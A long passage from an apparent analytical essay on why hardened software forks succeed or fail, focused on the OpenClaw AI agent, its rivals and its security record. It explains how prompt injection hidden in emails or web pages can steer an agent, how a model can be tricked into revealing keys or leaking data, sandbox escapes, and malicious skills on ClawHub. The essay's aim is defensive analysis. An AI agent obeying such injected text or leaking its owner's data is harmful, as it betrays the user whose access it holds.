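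A platform's owner has power over such a program even without choosing it for anyone. Disk encryption needs low-level components called drivers. Windows accepts only drivers with an approved signature, and developers need a Microsoft account to get one. At the end of March 2026 Idrassi reported that Microsoft had closed his account, according to heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard*. Linuxiac's *VeraCrypt Developer Says Microsoft Terminated Windows Signing Account* adds that he had received no warning or explanation. He could still update VeraCrypt on Linux and macOS, but most of its users are on Windows. The developer of WireGuard, a widely used VPN program, found his account suspended too.

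heise online reported that a solution was in sight. Had somebody found a serious flaw in VeraCrypt during those weeks, Idrassi could have written the fix within hours and had no way to deliver it to most of the people who needed it.

### Hardened container images

Companies now sell base images built for security, stripping out what the application doesn't need and rebuilding the image whenever a fix appears. Docker launched its range in May 2025 and made more than 1,000 images free on 17 December, keeping paid plans for customers who need certified compliance, customisation or faster fixes. By April 2026 the catalogue had more than 2,000 images and 500,000 downloads a day, according to Docker's *Why We Chose the Harder Path* (2026).

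At 500,000 downloads a day, Docker's hardened images come to about 15 million a month. Docker (2025) put all downloads from its public library at over 20 billion a month, so the hardened images account for about one in 1,300. These figures are counts of downloads, not users. Docker gave no matching number from the months when the images cost money, so dropping the price may have raised uptake a great deal or hardly at all.

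Besides price, Docker's engineers cite the effort of moving to an unfamiliar system. They say several teams bought hardened images built on a vendor's own Linux distribution, spent months on the move, and are still paying for images their own engineers haven't adopted. Docker has a commercial interest in this account because it sells the alternative, hardened versions of Debian and Alpine. If the account is true, it weakens the view that whoever ships the software decides, because the employers chose the safer product and their staff didn't use it.

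By contrast, one group at Attentive, a Docker customer, decided for the whole company and moved over 200 services to the hardened images. Attentive's principal engineer said the change was "completely transparent to product teams", which didn't have to do anything.

This market also has an unusual answer to the lemons problem. Companies run scanners that compare an image's contents with a public catalogue of known flaws, so a buyer can see the count fall from hundreds to nearly none. But sellers can manipulate the count. Docker accuses unnamed vendors of leaving flaws out of the feeds that scanners read, and of describing affected versions in a way that no real package matches. Docker attaches signed records to each of its images so that outsiders can check the contents.

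### Browser choice screens in Europe

If defaults decide what people use, removing a default should change what they use. Since 7 March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law aimed at the largest technology platforms, has required Apple and Google to show phone users in the EU a list of browsers and ask them to pick one.

The newest study, *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026), compared daily Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with that in 43 others, before and after the rule. From the fifteenth month on, Firefox use in the EU was about 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rule.

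The gap between the two systems probably comes from how many people saw the browser choice screen. Apple showed it to everyone who opened Safari after an update, and later showed it again to those who had kept Safari. Google showed it mainly on new or reset phones. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by a third to two thirds among Android users who saw it.

Firefox started with few users on iPhones. The two percentages, applied to its average daily use in the EU, amount to nearly 1.5 million extra daily users, in a union of about 450 million people. Mozilla reports in *Six Million Selections Later* that people had chosen Firefox on these screens more than six million times by May 2026, and that those who choose it there are five times as likely to stay. Mozilla calls the researchers independent, but it supplied their data and employs two of them.

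There seems to be no published figure for the share of people shown a choice screen who chose a privacy-minded browser. The European Commission reported in its 2026 review that Aloha, Ecosia, Qwant and DuckDuckGo had gained users, and Brave has credited the screens with part of its own growth. The closest evidence on shares comes from an experiment that Luca, Hunt and Amlani (2023) ran with Mozilla before the law took effect. Depending on the design of the screen, 54–62% of participants chose Chrome, probably the browser they knew best, 20–22% chose Firefox, and 11–19% chose Samsung's browser or Microsoft's Edge. The remaining 7–10% chose other browsers. So even when asked directly, at most about three in ten picked Firefox or a smaller browser.

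The same experiment found a strong default effect. Among people who saw no choice screen, 49% expected to keep using Samsung's browser or Edge, compared with only about 10% of those who had to choose. The default kept many people on a browser that few would have picked, but most of them wanted Chrome instead.

These results fit better with Allcott's 1.2% than they first seem to. A browser with a 1% share would more than double its use if 1.2% of everyone else chose it. Most hardened forks are so small that even a tiny shift away from the leader would be a large gain for them. Getting on the list is hard, though, because Apple and Google fill it largely with browsers that many people already download.

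### What the winners had in common

| Program | Who picked it | What had happened to the original | What they gained besides safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | Makers of operating systems | Its licence had become restrictive | A program they could ship for free |
| Alpine, in containers | Application developers | Nothing; the larger distributions carried on | Small, fast downloads |
| VeraCrypt | Users themselves | Its developers had abandoned it | Continued repairs for a program they relied on |
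| LibreSSL (did not win) | OpenBSD, and three Linux distributions for a time | It got new money and staff | Nothing much, and extra patching |

In the three winning cases, whoever made the choice gained a visible benefit and gave up little that they needed. SSH servers and clients still worked together, VeraCrypt could read the old disks, and most programs ran on Alpine. LibreSSL offered distributors better code, but adopting it meant permanent extra work, and OpenSSL's own code had since improved. In two of the three winning cases, the original had also become harder to use or been discontinued, but Alpine spread while its larger rivals were doing well.

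Three cases can't establish much, particularly since all three were chosen because they won. If a condition makes no difference and holds for half of all forks, three winners will all share it by luck one time in eight. Anyone who checks ten such conditions should therefore expect at least one to look like a rule. A proper test would also need to include forks that failed. Some of them may have had a willing distributor, good compatibility and a visible side benefit, and still have vanished without anyone writing about them.

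The condition for a fork's success with the most evidence is a failing original. In Robles and González-Barahona's sample, about two thirds of the forks that outlived their originals were revivals. No comparable count exists for forks that a distributor adopted.

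## OpenClaw and its hardened rivals in 2026

OpenClaw was thriving when other developers tried to build safer alternatives to it. It is an open-source AI agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started as a weekend project in November 2025. By April 2026 it had more stars than any other software project on GitHub, and its maintainers were disclosing nearly five security flaws a day. Rivals appeared within days of when it first became famous, and some promised to be safer.

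### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a computer the user controls, and a language model decides what it does. A program called the Gateway runs all the time and connects the other parts. The user talks to the agent through channels, which are ordinary messaging accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services. The model can be hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a smaller one can run on the user's own machine. Tools are the actions the model can ask for, such as running a command, editing a file or operating a browser. Skills describe how to do particular tasks with those tools. Users can download them from a public library called ClawHub, which held more than 44,000 skills in May 2026, according to *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* (2026).

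*Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article about a newer rival, describes the loop that both programs follow:

1. The agent assembles a prompt from its instructions, its list of tools and skills, its stored memories and the conversation so far, including the latest message.
2. If the prompt is too long for the model, the model first summarises the older messages.
3. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool or skill.
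4. The agent carries out the request and sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. This repeats until the model produces a reply.

The announcement of OpenClaw 2.0 gave an example of how the agent can be useful. A user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find out, and it searches the user's email for the receipt and sends the brother the answer. To do this, it needs permission to read and send messages and search the mailbox, which would also let it send the mailbox's contents to a stranger.

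An attacker can try to manipulate OpenClaw without breaking into anything, by hiding instructions in an email, a web page or a document. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the outside text in the same prompt and cannot reliably tell which to obey. OpenClaw marks outside text as untrusted before the model sees it, but its developers concede in their security notes for version 2.0, *v2026.8.1* (2026), that hostile text can still influence the model.

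An agent like OpenClaw is more difficult to harden than a browser. A browser's developers can stop web pages from reading the user's files and few people miss anything, but an agent that can't read files can't do much of what people installed it for. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous.

### From weekend project to 388,000 stars

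OpenClaw was previously called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars, 10,000 commits and 600 contributors on 15 February, less than three months after the first commit. Growth peaked at about 40,000 new stars a week in early February and had fallen to 1,700 a week by May. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits on 26 August, which implies about 1,000 new stars a week over the summer. Steinberger now works at OpenAI, and a foundation employs some of the other maintainers.

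Safety became a selling point almost immediately. The founder of ai.com, who had bought the domain for $70 million, advertised a "secure implementation of OpenClaw" around the time of the February Super Bowl. Willison thought it looked like vaporware, since visitors could only reserve a name on the site.

### The security record

Many early users made the Gateway reachable from the public internet. The scanning company Censys found 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, according to SecurityWeek (2026). AISLE, a company that looks for software flaws, soon cited more than 42,000, of which 93% could be attacked because of their default configuration. By March the Shadowserver Foundation, which also scans the internet, had confirmed more than 135,000 in 82 countries. These counts come from different scans, so they show the rise only roughly, and none of them measures how many installations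 attackers entered.

Researchers report flaws to a GitHub project through private advisories, which the maintainers either publish or reject. OpenClaw released its totals for 10 January to 30 April 2026:

| Outcome | All reports | Reports marked critical |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 535 | 14 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 |
| Neither | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 1,309 | 109 |

That is about 12 reports a day. According to Steinberger, the confirmed flaws included faulty logins, confusion over permissions, and connections that gained wider permissions after reconnecting. Others let commands escape the sandbox, handled system settings unsafely or bypassed user approval. He wrote that typical invalid reports were about the agent's ability to run commands, which it was built to do.

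Steinberger's account comes from the project under criticism, whose maintainers decide what counts as a flaw. They designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent. If the owner lets a colleague talk to the agent and the colleague uses it to read the owner's files, the maintainers consider that intended behavior. The figure of 535 therefore leaves out some dangers to people who share an agent. It probably overstates the danger to people who use one alone, since Steinberger says most of the hardening addresses threats from other users.

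The total also reflects how hard people looked for flaws. AISLE says it alone found the flaws behind about one in five of OpenClaw's advisories. A less popular agent with the same number of flaws would have had far fewer advisories published.

Similar caution applies to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and recorded serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then wrote as if this were the normal setup. He is right that the guardrails are not normally disabled, but owners who accept the defaults do run without a sandbox in the main session. According to the program's README, tools there run directly on the computer unless the user configures sandboxing.

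### Rivals written from scratch

OSSInsight's *116,000 Stars in 8 Weeks* (2026) examined the code of four rivals started between 31 January and 13 February, and found that all four were new implementations rather than forks. IronClaw, a fifth rival, is also a rewrite, since it is written in Rust and OpenClaw is in TypeScript.

OpenClaw's code changes so quickly that developers have a good reason not to fork it. Between 15 February and 26 August, its developers added about 70,000 commits, or 365 a day. Even a fork with few changes of its own would have constantly run into conflicts. Writing a basic agent from scratch seems to have been easier, since four teams did it within a few weeks.

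**NanoClaw** is the clearest case of a hardened variant. Each agent runs in its own container and can reach only the folders its owner has attached, and the code is meant to be short enough to read. The container does little to prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. It therefore lowers H, the harm from an attack in the rule for when to switch, and leaves the chance of an attack about the same. If one agent in 50 were hijacked each year and the container cut the harm from $5,000 to $3,000, the owner would save $40 a year on average. The container also can't protect what the owner puts inside it, so an agent with access to a mailbox can still misuse that mailbox.

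**IronClaw**, from the company NEAR AI, focuses on protecting credentials. An agent needs a password or access key to read its owner's email, and if the model can see that key, an attacker can send a message telling the model to repeat it. IronClaw hides keys from the model and adds them to a request only when it goes out to the service. This prevents the model from revealing the keys, though an attacker could still direct it to use the mailbox.

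**nanobot** comes from a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. Its makers promote its small size, claiming "99% fewer lines of code than OpenClaw". OSSInsight ran their counting script and got 5,551 lines for the core, which it thought one developer could audit in an afternoon. With the messaging channels and other parts, the program has about 30,000 lines, 89% fewer than OpenClaw's 270,000.

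A careful security review of the core would take one person about 19 hours, rather than an afternoon, at a reasonable speed of 300 lines an hour. All of nanobot would take about 100 hours and OpenClaw about 900. Reading a program's own code would also miss problems in the libraries it uses. nanobot's developers had to remove one, LiteLLM, after a warning that attackers had tampered with it. The Coldcard thefts had already shown that a serious flaw can go unnoticed for years in a small public codebase.

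**ZeroClaw** is marketed as able to run on cheap hardware. Its makers say it needs less than five megabytes of memory, compared with more than a gigabyte for OpenClaw, and starts in under ten milliseconds. OSSInsight doubted some of the makers' figures, especially their claim that OpenClaw takes over 500 seconds to start on a slow processor. ZeroClaw has more than 270,000 lines of Rust, so it would take as long to audit as OpenClaw. PicoClaw, from the hardware maker Sipeed, is also marketed for its portability.

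### What the stars show

| Program | Main selling point | Stars, 26 March 2026 | Stars, 21 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many channels and skills | 336,105 | 373,616 |
| Hermes Agent | Memory and self-written skills | No figure | 160,175 |
| nanobot | Short code | 36,283 | 42,873 |
| ZeroClaw | Little memory, fast start | 28,790 | 31,500 |
| NanoClaw | A container for each agent | 25,489 | 29,143 |
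| PicoClaw | Runs on any processor | 26,142 | 29,121 |
| IronClaw | Credentials kept from the model | No figure | 12,305 |

The March figures are from OSSInsight and the May figures are from *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent*. NanoClaw had 7.6% as many stars as OpenClaw in March and 7.8% in May, so it barely gained on OpenClaw. In those eight weeks OpenClaw added 37,511 stars, more than NanoClaw had in total. The two rivals that promoted safety most directly, NanoClaw and IronClaw, had fewer stars than nanobot and ZeroClaw. This fits the view that users don't choose on security, though nobody knows how many people starred nanobot because its short code is easier to check.

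Star counts are a poor measure of usage, as the fake-star research showed. People also seldom remove a star, so the counts can't show users leaving OpenClaw. The same person may have starred every program in the table.

OSSInsight tried to gauge real use better by comparing each project's GitHub stars with its issues, the bug reports and requests that people file. OpenClaw had about 47 issues per 1,000 stars, nanobot 22, NanoClaw 21 and ZeroClaw 12. A higher ratio may mean that more people run the program or simply that it has more bugs. Some of OpenClaw's issues may also come from contributors who use AI tools to search the code for things to report, a practice its maintainers have complained about.

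By 26 March, people had made 8,778 copies of NanoClaw with GitHub's fork button, or 34 for every 100 stars, compared with 20 for OpenClaw. OSSInsight expects most of them to be personal assistants that their owners have customised and will never merge back, though it says some may have been made while following a tutorial. If most are customised, many NanoClaw users now maintain their own soft forks. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that even popular forks often miss the original's fixes, and an individual's private assistant is likely to miss more.

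### Downloads and traffic

OpenClaw's lead is even larger in downloads. In May, people and machines downloaded its main package 5,344,931 times a week from npm, the standard registry for JavaScript packages. Hermes Agent had 53,134 weekly downloads from PyPI, the Python equivalent, about one hundredth as many.

Much of the difference comes from build machines and frequent releases, which inflate download totals. OpenClaw had 62 releases in the 30 days to 21 May, or more than 14 a week. If every installation had downloaded every release, 5.3 million weekly downloads would have come from only about 370,000 installations. The true number could be higher because most users surely skipped some releases, particularly test versions, but excluding downloads by build machines would lower it. PyPI's download count leaves out copies that people install directly from the source code.

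OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from programs to many companies' models, measures something closer to activity. It publishes how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) each program processes:

| Date | Hermes Agent, tokens a day | OpenClaw, tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2026 | 224 billion | 186 billion |
| 21 May 2026 | 458 billion | 173 billion |

By 21 May Hermes had also passed OpenClaw in total tokens processed on OpenRouter since launch, with 8.14 trillion to 7.18 trillion. If Hermes's traffic rose steadily between the two dates, nearly half of its total came in those eleven days.

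OpenRouter's rankings cover only requests sent through its service by programs that agree to be listed. They leave out people who connect to a model company directly, run a model at home or use an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, all of which OpenClaw supports. The rankings also count tokens rather than people, and one agent that works through the night may use more tokens than hundreds of agents that answer an occasional message.

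*OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* attributes much of the gap in total token use to design, because OpenClaw must resend its background information in each new session while Hermes can reuse what it has learned. That would make Hermes use fewer tokens per task, so it can't explain why Hermes uses more in total. If the claim is correct, the traffic figures understate Hermes's lead. But *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports complaints that Hermes is less efficient, and if those are right, the figures overstate its lead.

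Hermes's traffic works out to over 250 times as many tokens per download as OpenClaw's, so downloads, traffic, or both are clearly a bad measure of how many people use these programs.

### How Hermes Agent overtook OpenClaw

Nous Research, an AI laboratory in New York, launched Hermes Agent in February 2026. Its abilities largely overlap with OpenClaw's, and its main attraction is that it learns from its own work. After working on a problem for a long time or recovering from an error, it writes a skill describing what it did if it judges that it succeeded. Another part of the program archives skills that have gone unused for 90 days, and a model decides which of the others to keep or merge. Hermes also keeps one file of its user's preferences and another of lessons learned, and it can search a database of past conversations.

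A major release on 7 May added a shared task board for several agents and a way to check on long-running work. Three days later Hermes passed OpenClaw in daily traffic. Over the next eleven days, OpenClaw's traffic fell by 13 billion tokens a day while Hermes's rose by 234 billion, so OpenClaw's net loss can explain only a small part of Hermes's growth. New OpenClaw users could have replaced some who left, but Hermes's growth probably also came from people who had never used OpenClaw, or from existing Hermes users who gave it more work.

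Some users may also have moved to Hermes because they thought it was safer. By 21 May it had no agent-specific entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, whereas OpenClaw had received nine in four days in March, the worst of them rated 9.9 out of 10. Hermes's May release also fixed eight urgent security problems and began hiding secrets by default.

Hermes's clean public record is weak evidence of safety because far fewer people were looking for flaws in it, the same reason Cook gave about defences that few machines use. The eight urgent fixes show that Hermes had serious flaws, which its developers repaired before they became public.

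Complaints about OpenClaw suggest that features and reliability mattered more to users than security. *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* lists the most upvoted ones on Reddit as updates that broke things, agents that forgot earlier instructions, and too much time spent on configuration. By one estimate, a quarter of releases stopped replies from arriving on at least one channel. Security isn't among the listed complaints, though it had become a main topic of discussion about OpenClaw on Hacker News, a technology forum.

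The timing supports the same conclusion. OpenClaw's worst security news came between January and March, but interest in Hermes accelerated in late April and May, after releases that made it easier to use. NanoClaw and IronClaw offered safety more directly but grew far less than Hermes. Security may still have played a role, because people may want a safer agent only if it can do as much as the one they have, and Hermes may have been the first rival to come close. Under the rule for when to switch, a small gain in safety can be enough when F, the value of the lost features, is near zero.

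Hermes's rise is harder to reconcile with the compatibility view. OpenClaw connected to more than 50 messaging services and had ClawHub's 44,000 skills, some of them malicious, while Hermes connected to about 20 services and had a much smaller library. Both programs work with plain instruction files, and Hermes can write its own, so a large skill library is less of a barrier to competitors than a phone's selection of apps.

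Some operators use Hermes without giving up OpenClaw. They typically use OpenClaw to receive messages and pass difficult tasks to Hermes. Kilo, a company whose own agent competes with both, compiled opinions from Reddit threads and found that 35% of the operators were staying with OpenClaw, 30% had switched to Hermes, 20% ran both and 15% were holding off. These were people who chose to post, and some of those holding off suspected that new accounts were promoting Hermes in a coordinated way.

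### What OpenClaw adopted

OpenClaw's maintainers were hardening it before most of its rivals existed. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), the release notes for an early January version, announced that strangers could no longer direct the agent by messaging it unless the owner approved them. That version already had a sandbox. Over the following months, the maintainers moved functions from the core into plugins so that a typical installation runs less code.

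OpenClaw's developers had help that no rival in the table seems to have matched. Steinberger lists engineering time from NVIDIA, which also makes NemoClaw, a hardened version of OpenClaw. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, Microsoft and GitHub helped through a security fund, and OpenAI provided free use of its models and a tool for finding flaws. OpenSSL's developers similarly received money and staff after Heartbleed, and LibreSSL's advantage shrank. When software that millions rely on gets into trouble, it attracts help, and its developers can fix it faster than rivals can win over its users.

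Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, was the largest update in the project's history. It combined more than 16,000 code changes from 933 contributors, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. The developers had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, and security was one of many other areas they reworked.

| Idea | Rival that promoted it | What OpenClaw 2.0 offers | Limits |
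|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the agent | NanoClaw | Separate sandboxes for guests and for code from outside contributors | Commands still run directly on the computer by default |
| Keep credentials from the model | IronClaw | A store that adds protected keys to outgoing web requests | Covers only some kinds of request, and the stored keys are unencrypted |
| Store data in SQLite, a small database | ZeroClaw | Conversations moved into SQLite | Not mainly a security measure |

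The resemblance doesn't prove that OpenClaw's maintainers copied anyone. OSSInsight notes only that ZeroClaw used SQLite before OpenClaw's developers had a similar discussion, and hiding credentials is an old idea. OpenClaw also had a sandbox before NanoClaw existed. Still, a user who wanted containers or hidden credentials now has less reason to leave OpenClaw.

Version 2.0 tightens one default that mattered a good deal in the spring. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that the installer now stops if the user's choices would put OpenClaw on a network without a login. That should leave fewer new installations open to strangers. Other changes apply only to new users or new sessions. Existing conversations keep their old permissions unless someone changes them, and plugins that were already turned on keep their access.

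TechSpot summed up the main omission as "Sandboxing remains off by default". ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, makes the same criticism and adds that stored secrets are unencrypted. The experiment with Bing suggests that few people will turn the sandbox on, and those who do will probably be the careful users who need it least.

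The maintainers have a reason for leaving the sandbox off by default. They told GitHub that users complained about tighter restrictions on which files an agent could reach, while looser ones risked security incidents. The upgrade to OpenClaw 2.0 caused trouble even without a default sandbox. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that some users upgraded smoothly, but others lost automations or their Gateway stopped working.

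Fedora's developers faced the same problem with SELinux and solved it by confining only a few services. A limited sandbox could work for OpenClaw too. If a strict sandbox prevented 80% of the harm but only 5% of users turned it on, it would prevent 4% of all harm. A mild one that prevented only 10% but was on by default would prevent 7%, even if 30% of users switched it off. Nobody has measured any of these figures for agents.

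### The Trail of Bits audit

In September OpenClaw's developers reported the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. The audit was part of a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme, which pairs the company's engineers and OpenAI's models with the maintainers of open-source projects. In its first week the programme covered 19 projects and found hundreds of bugs.

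ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the developers' own post, reports that the auditors confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. In some cases a permission that applied to an agent's first step did not carry over to later steps. In others the program used several names for the same thing, or checked one resource and then acted on another. Long-running agents could also keep access that their owner had withdrawn. Version 2.0 and a long-term support version, 2026.7.33, fix every flaw that needed action.

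None of the 24 flaws that the auditors found was critical. Of the 535 flaws that OpenClaw published up to April, 14 (2.6%) were critical. At that rate, a set of 24 would contain no critical flaws about 53% of the time. The audit is therefore compatible both with OpenClaw having become much safer since the spring and with its safety having changed little.

The audit does give users an outsider's judgement of a program whose safety they can't assess themselves, which they can't easily get from a small rival. The judgement is not wholly independent, since OpenAI co-runs the programme, supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger. But Akerlof's skilled merchants also had something to sell, and users have a sensible reason to choose an audited program over an unaudited one, even if the unaudited one is better designed.

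## What could make open agents safer in use

Auditors can find flaws in OpenClaw's code, but even flawless code would leave the agent open to prompt injection. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) traces the danger to the basic design, in which one loop takes in untrusted text, acts on its own, accepts add-ons and has wide access to the computer. People who want open agents to be safer have mostly backed one of five strategies: building a safer rival, changing OpenClaw's defaults, containing whatever agent the user runs, checking skills before anyone installs them, or getting employers, platforms and governments to require safety. The strategies differ mainly in who bears the burden of protection.

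### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the disadvantages of a safe system compared with an unsafe one, which may include slower development, greater use of computing power or weaker performance. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, popularised the term in a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*. He described two ways to deal with the tax, persuading people to accept it and making it smaller.

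For someone choosing an agent, the tax is the features lost every year plus the one-off switching cost, which together form the right-hand side of the rule for when to switch. The history of forks shows that the tax also depends on how many people share it. If keeping a hardened agent up to date takes two engineers at $200,000 each, the cost is $40 a year per user with 10,000 users and 40 cents with a million. Similarly, each distributor that dropped LibreSSL left fewer to share the patching. The tax also depends on who delivers the protection. Users have to switch to get it from a fork, but not if it arrives in an ordinary update, as SELinux did for Android owners.

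NanoClaw's creator, Gavriel Cohen, thinks people overestimate the tax. In *NanoClaw V2* (2026), he argues that most of it is one-time design work, "not an ongoing tax". Browser forks suggest otherwise, because the main burden for Vivaldi's and LibreWolf's developers is upkeep. NanoClaw's own developers rewrote the whole program within twelve weeks of starting it.

### Building a safer rival

Cohen argues that there is room for a rival because OpenClaw offered great value to people who ignored its risks, which most businesses could not do. If so, a safe agent that could do the same work would already have willing customers. The best precedent is OpenSSH, but the original SSH had a restrictive licence, whereas anyone may ship OpenClaw.

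NanoClaw's early growth doesn't suggest a large unmet demand. Docker (2026) reported that NanoClaw had more than 20,000 stars when the two companies announced their partnership on 13 March. It gained at most 5,500 in the next 13 days and about 3,650 in the following eight weeks, even though Cohen released version 2, with many more abilities, in the middle of those eight weeks.

Small teams used to fork large programs because rewriting them took too much work. AI coding tools have made rewriting easier, and four teams wrote rivals to OpenClaw within a few weeks. A team that writes its own program never has to rebase onto OpenClaw, whose maintainers published 106 releases in 230 days, according to Webteractive's *OpenClaw 2.0*. But the team has to find the flaws in its code itself.

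NanoClaw's developers avoid part of this work by building on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which supplies memory and tools and handles long conversations. NanoClaw therefore depends on Anthropic much as GrapheneOS depends on Google. Docker (2026) advertises NanoClaw as 15 core source files that a team can easily inspect, but this count leaves out Claude Code, so reading all 15 covers little of the code that runs.

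AI may also reduce the work of maintaining a fork, since a tool that can write an agent in weeks should be able to adapt a fix in minutes. But the original project's maintainers have the same tools, and so do attackers who study published fixes. In browsers, AI's first clear effect was to give forks far more fixes to deliver.

Switching is also easier than it was for phones. According to OpenClaw, its skills follow a shared format, AgentSkills, and its installer recognises bundles made for the coding agents Codex, Claude and Cursor. A skill written for one agent may therefore work in another. A program that also copied the owner's memories and message settings would remove most of the remaining work. Easy switching helps a safer rival win users but makes it just as easy for them to leave, so whether they stay would depend on the features they lose. It also lets malicious skills move between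 agents as easily as useful ones.

### Changing the original's defaults

A change to OpenClaw's defaults would reach far more people than any rival has. Fedora and Android set a precedent when they turned SELinux on for everyone after limiting what it blocked.

OpenClaw's maintainers have already changed some defaults. From the version described in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, the installer blocks a plugin if the built-in scan finds dangerous code or fails to finish, unless the user overrides it. But the sandbox and the setting that makes the agent ask before running commands are still off by default. The maintainers defend these choices as right for one trusted person running their own assistant, and offer teams a hardened set-up that requires only changes to settings. Its six steps include sandboxing every session, putting an identity check in front of the Gateway, moving passwords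 into protected storage and scheduling regular audits. A company's security staff could do this in a day or two, but few people running an assistant on a home computer will try.

The main objection is that an agent's danger and usefulness come from the same access. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who later became OpenClaw's lead security adviser, told The Register that "the value proposition requires punching holes through every boundary", a remark quoted in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Anthropic has far more staff than OpenClaw's foundation, but it has also left much of the security work to users. *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, part of the Claude Code manual, tells them to turn the sandbox on and "fix what it breaks". The sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs, not its file tools or its connections to other services.

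A strict default should prevent at least as much harm as an optional sandbox, because people who would have turned the sandbox on will leave it on, and so will some others. It could prevent less if annoyed users moved to a less safe agent, or stayed on the previous version and missed later fixes, as some Bitcoin node operators did to avoid Core's version 30. OpenClaw's maintainers also worry about losing users to Hermes, which could happen even if nobody became less safe.

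### Containing any agent from outside

Docker Sandboxes and NVIDIA's NemoClaw restrict the agent's environment without changing the agent itself. Docker runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which the user can delete at any time. The agent sees only the project folder the user shares. A flaw in the host's kernel might let an agent escape an ordinary container, but an agent in a microVM would reach only the virtual machine's kernel. Because damage stays inside the microVM, the agent can install software and change settings without asking.

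With one command, NemoClaw installs OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell. NVIDIA argues that earlier methods offered only two of safety, capability and autonomy at a time. A safe, autonomous agent lacks the access it needs, a safe, capable agent keeps asking for approval, and a capable, autonomous agent has to enforce its own restrictions.

OpenShell moves the rules into a separate program that the agent can't change. NVIDIA compares this to the way a browser isolates its tabs. The agent starts with no permissions, and the owner's rules specify which program may contact which address, and how. An agent that hits a limit can propose a new rule for its owner to approve. OpenShell can also send sensitive requests to a model on the owner's machine.

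GrapheneOS's sandboxed Google Play is the closest precedent for sandboxing an agent, because it confined a program that GrapheneOS's developers had not written and could not change. A sandbox's developers also don't need to predict which agent will become most popular. NemoClaw runs both Hermes and OpenClaw, and OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, endorsed NemoClaw at its launch, according to TechInformed. On 1 December NVIDIA listed companies that had adopted OpenShell, including IBM, Palantir and Nous Research, which makes Hermes, but did not say how many users OpenShell has.

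Enclosures need upkeep too. NemoClaw was still an early preview at version 0.0.140, and NVIDIA records steady repairs to its support for each agent. Over six releases, its developers moved one agent, LangChain's Deep Agents Code, from version 0.1.71 to 0.1.87. They change little of the agents' code but still have to keep up with every project they support.

As with NanoClaw's containers, the more serious problem is that a confined agent can still misuse the access it needs. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company Lasso found ways to manipulate agents inside NemoClaw into leaking data. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out a "lethal trifecta". Cohen widens the third part to any sensitive action, since a tricked agent can issue a refund or delete emails without leaking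 anything.

NanoClaw's second version addresses this by dividing work between agents. One agent can read the web but holds nothing sensitive, while another holds the sensitive data but can't reach the web. The owner approves messages between them and can also require approval before an agent uses a password.

By Herley's method, approvals can quickly cost more than they save. Suppose the owner approves 20 requests a day at six seconds each. That takes about 12 hours a year, worth $176 at Herley's $14.50 an hour. If attackers hijack one agent in 50 each year and each attack costs $5,000, the average yearly loss is $100 per agent, so the approvals would cost more than they saved even if they stopped every attack. They could save money only if the owner handled fewer than about 11 a day. Cohen warns that people approve requests without reading them when the requests come with too little context.

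Owners also keep granting more access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May it routinely granted that access because its developers got more done with it. Better safeguards had made failures less likely, but wider access increases the damage one failure can do. If the chance of failure halves while the possible damage triples, the expected loss rises by half.

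### Checking the skills

A user who installs a malicious skill gives an attacker the agent's access, with no hidden email needed. In early 2026, Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of them from a single campaign, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Someone who picked ten skills at random would have had a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious one, though people who chose well-known skills probably ran a lower risk.

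ClawHub responded by sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. OpenClaw describes the process:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into one archive and computes a fingerprint that would change if any file changed.
2. It looks for that fingerprint among the files VirusTotal has already examined.
3. If VirusTotal has no AI analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploads the archive, and a language model summarises what the skill does, whatever its description claims.
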